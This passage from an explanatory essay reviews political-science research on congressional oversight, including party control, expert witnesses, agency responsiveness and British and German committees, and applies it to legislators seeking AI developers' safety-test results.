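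Party control also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, officials' share of witnesses at hearings on legislation fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from universities and think tanks rose by two points. If the pattern holds, the new Democratic House will hear a little less from the Commerce Department's testers and a little more from outside experts.

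Ban and colleagues also provide the best evidence on technical staff. They compared the two House committees that had relied most on the Office of Technology Assessment with other committees, before and after Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. The share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24% at the two committees relative to the others. The researchers suggest that a committee needs knowledgeable staff to find and prepare expert witnesses, but House Republicans also cut committee staff that year, which may have contributed to the decline.

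This finding comes from only two committees, but it probably applies to AI better than most findings do, because it concerns Congress's own ability to handle technical subjects. Minority members are likely to feel the shortage more, since the majority usually controls about two-thirds of a House committee's staff budget. Hassan got around it by having GAO's investigators test the chatbots.

### Requests without an audience

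Much oversight happens out of public view. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) suggests that Congress oversees the executive far more often than earlier research assumed. *Who Polices the Administrative State?* (Lowande 2018) uses the correspondence logs of 16 agencies, covering about 50,000 contacts from members of Congress between 2007 and 2011. Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush during this period, and some agencies became more liberal. If members used oversight mainly to attack their opponents, Republicans should have contacted those agencies more and Democrats less.

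Ideological distance from an agency appears to have had little effect on whether members of Congress contacted it. A member had about a 36% chance of contacting a given agency in each Congress, and a typical increase in ideological distance probably raised that figure by no more than 0.7%, according to Lowande's own summary, *Who polices the administrative state?* (LegBranch, 2018). Sitting on the relevant committee and poor performance by the agency mattered more.

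Lowande suspects that members behave differently when nobody is watching, but calls this a hunch. Devin Judge-Lord and colleagues coded more than 511,000 records of contacts with agencies from 2007 to 2020 and found that over 80% of the contacts were on behalf of constituents, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. Many of these are routine, such as a letter about a veteran's pension, and are a poor guide to how members pursue test results. Greg Casar's letters to OpenAI were public, which makes them more like hearings than like the quiet contacts Lowande had in mind.

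A legislator's party affects how agencies respond to requests. Lowande's *Politicization and Responsiveness in Executive Agencies*, which covers more than 24,000 requests to 13 agencies from 2007 to 2014, finds that agencies gave priority to policy requests from members of the majority party in Congress. Where presidents had used appointments to tighten their control, agencies favoured the president's party and became less responsive overall. Early in President Trump's first term, Democrats counted 107 letters that the executive branch had not answered. POGO's *Congressional Letters to Agencies Going Unanswered* notes that the Republican senator Chuck Grassley also complained about unanswered letters.

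Neither party appears to have received public replies to its 2026 letters about federal AI testing, which fits this pattern. The findings apply less well to developers, which have no presidential appointees and must deal with whichever party wins next.

### What sets off oversight

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways Congress monitors agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot problems and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly prefer alarms, which take less of their time and point them to problems voters care about. Their argument is theoretical, not statistical, but it has shaped much of the later research.

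On this view, members who wait for a scandal before asking questions may still be doing their job. The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in August were responding to an alarm that Hugging Face raised when it announced a break-in.

But alarms work only if someone outside notices the problem. Farmers notice when a subsidy payment is late, but nobody outside a developer is likely to notice a badly designed biology test. Whistleblowers can report some of these problems, but legislators who want to know about safety tests still need more routine monitoring than McCubbins and Schwartz thought necessary for agencies.

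### Whether publicity has consequences

Using data from 1953 to 2006, political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler estimated that 20 extra days of investigative hearings in a month lowered the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. In data from 1898 to 2014, they found that divided control of the House and the presidency led to 44 more days of investigations than unified control, according to LegBranch.

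Lowande and Justin Peck found further evidence that elections drive this pattern. Before voters elected senators directly, divided government made no difference to how much the Senate investigated. Once sitting senators had to campaign for votes, divided government began to affect Senate investigations as it did those in the House.

These results give some support to both sides. Members investigate more when they can gain politically, but the investigations also hurt presidents enough to give presidents a reason to respond. The main difficulty for minority members is that the majority decides how many days of hearings to hold. Unlike a president, a developer has no approval rating to protect, but its customers, investors and employees may care about its reputation.

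Publicity probably works better when someone can follow it with action. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein found that oversight significantly affects agencies, but attributed this effect to the credible threat of legislation. Minority members can rarely make that threat alone, but they can make it more credible by working with members of the majority, as Richard Blumenthal has done with Josh Hawley on AI testing.

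None of these researchers followed a question from one Congress into a later investigation, so the claim about the public record rests on individual cases. One involves tobacco companies, which also held technical research the public could not see. In April 1994, the heads of seven companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Internal documents later undermined their testimony, although prosecutors brought no perjury charges. Waxman, who chaired the subcommittee, lost the chairmanship when Republicans won the House that November. In July 1995, as a minority member, he read internal Philip Morris research on nicotine into the Congressional Record.

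Waxman showed that a minority member can publicise a company's secret research without the majority's permission, but only after the documents have got out of the company. An AI developer's logs might reach a member in the same way, through a whistleblower or a lawsuit, but members cannot rely on this.

There is also some evidence that committees increase their oversight when their party has just taken the presidency and already controls Congress, apparently to revisit what agencies did under the other party (MacDonald and McGrath 2016). Democrats could not be in that position before 2029.

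Democrats may not grandstand less when they take over the House. Park's estimates imply that members grandstand about as much after moving from the minority to the majority if the other party keeps the presidency. Both parties seem to make more political speeches under divided government, though this part of the estimate is imprecise.

### Evidence from Britain and Germany

Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London measured the influence of British select committees more directly. In *Selective Influence* (2011), they tracked recommendations from seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations and implemented a similar share. It was more willing to make small changes, but about a third of the recommendations for major changes also succeeded.

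The government had probably planned to do some of this anyway, so the figures may overstate the committees' influence. They may also leave out some of that influence, since Russell and Benton's interviews suggested that ministers and officials sometimes made more careful decisions because they expected a committee to question them.

Select committees usually try to agree on their reports across party lines, so we can infer little from the results about what opposition MPs can achieve alone. Ministers can also accept many recommendations without disclosing information or embarrassing anyone, so requests for disclosure like the science committee's call in 2024 to name uncooperative developers probably succeed less often than the average recommendation.

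In a 2020 article, Daniel Höhmann and Ulrich Sieberer studied questions asked in the German Bundestag from 1980 to 2017. They found that members of governing parties use questions to monitor ministries run by their coalition partners, especially when the parties disagree on policy. These members usually have little to gain from embarrassing their own government, which suggests that they ask because they want the information.

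Opposition members have more reason to seek publicity. They submit nearly all of the Bundestag's minor interpellations, which numbered more than 11,000 between 2017 and 2021. Some of these are surely political positioning, given how many there were, but the number of questions does not measure how much the answers disclosed.

A better study would check whether each answer contained a fact that the government had not already published. By that measure, the German government's admission that its cybersecurity agency had not tested Mythos would count as new information, even if the members who asked also wanted publicity.
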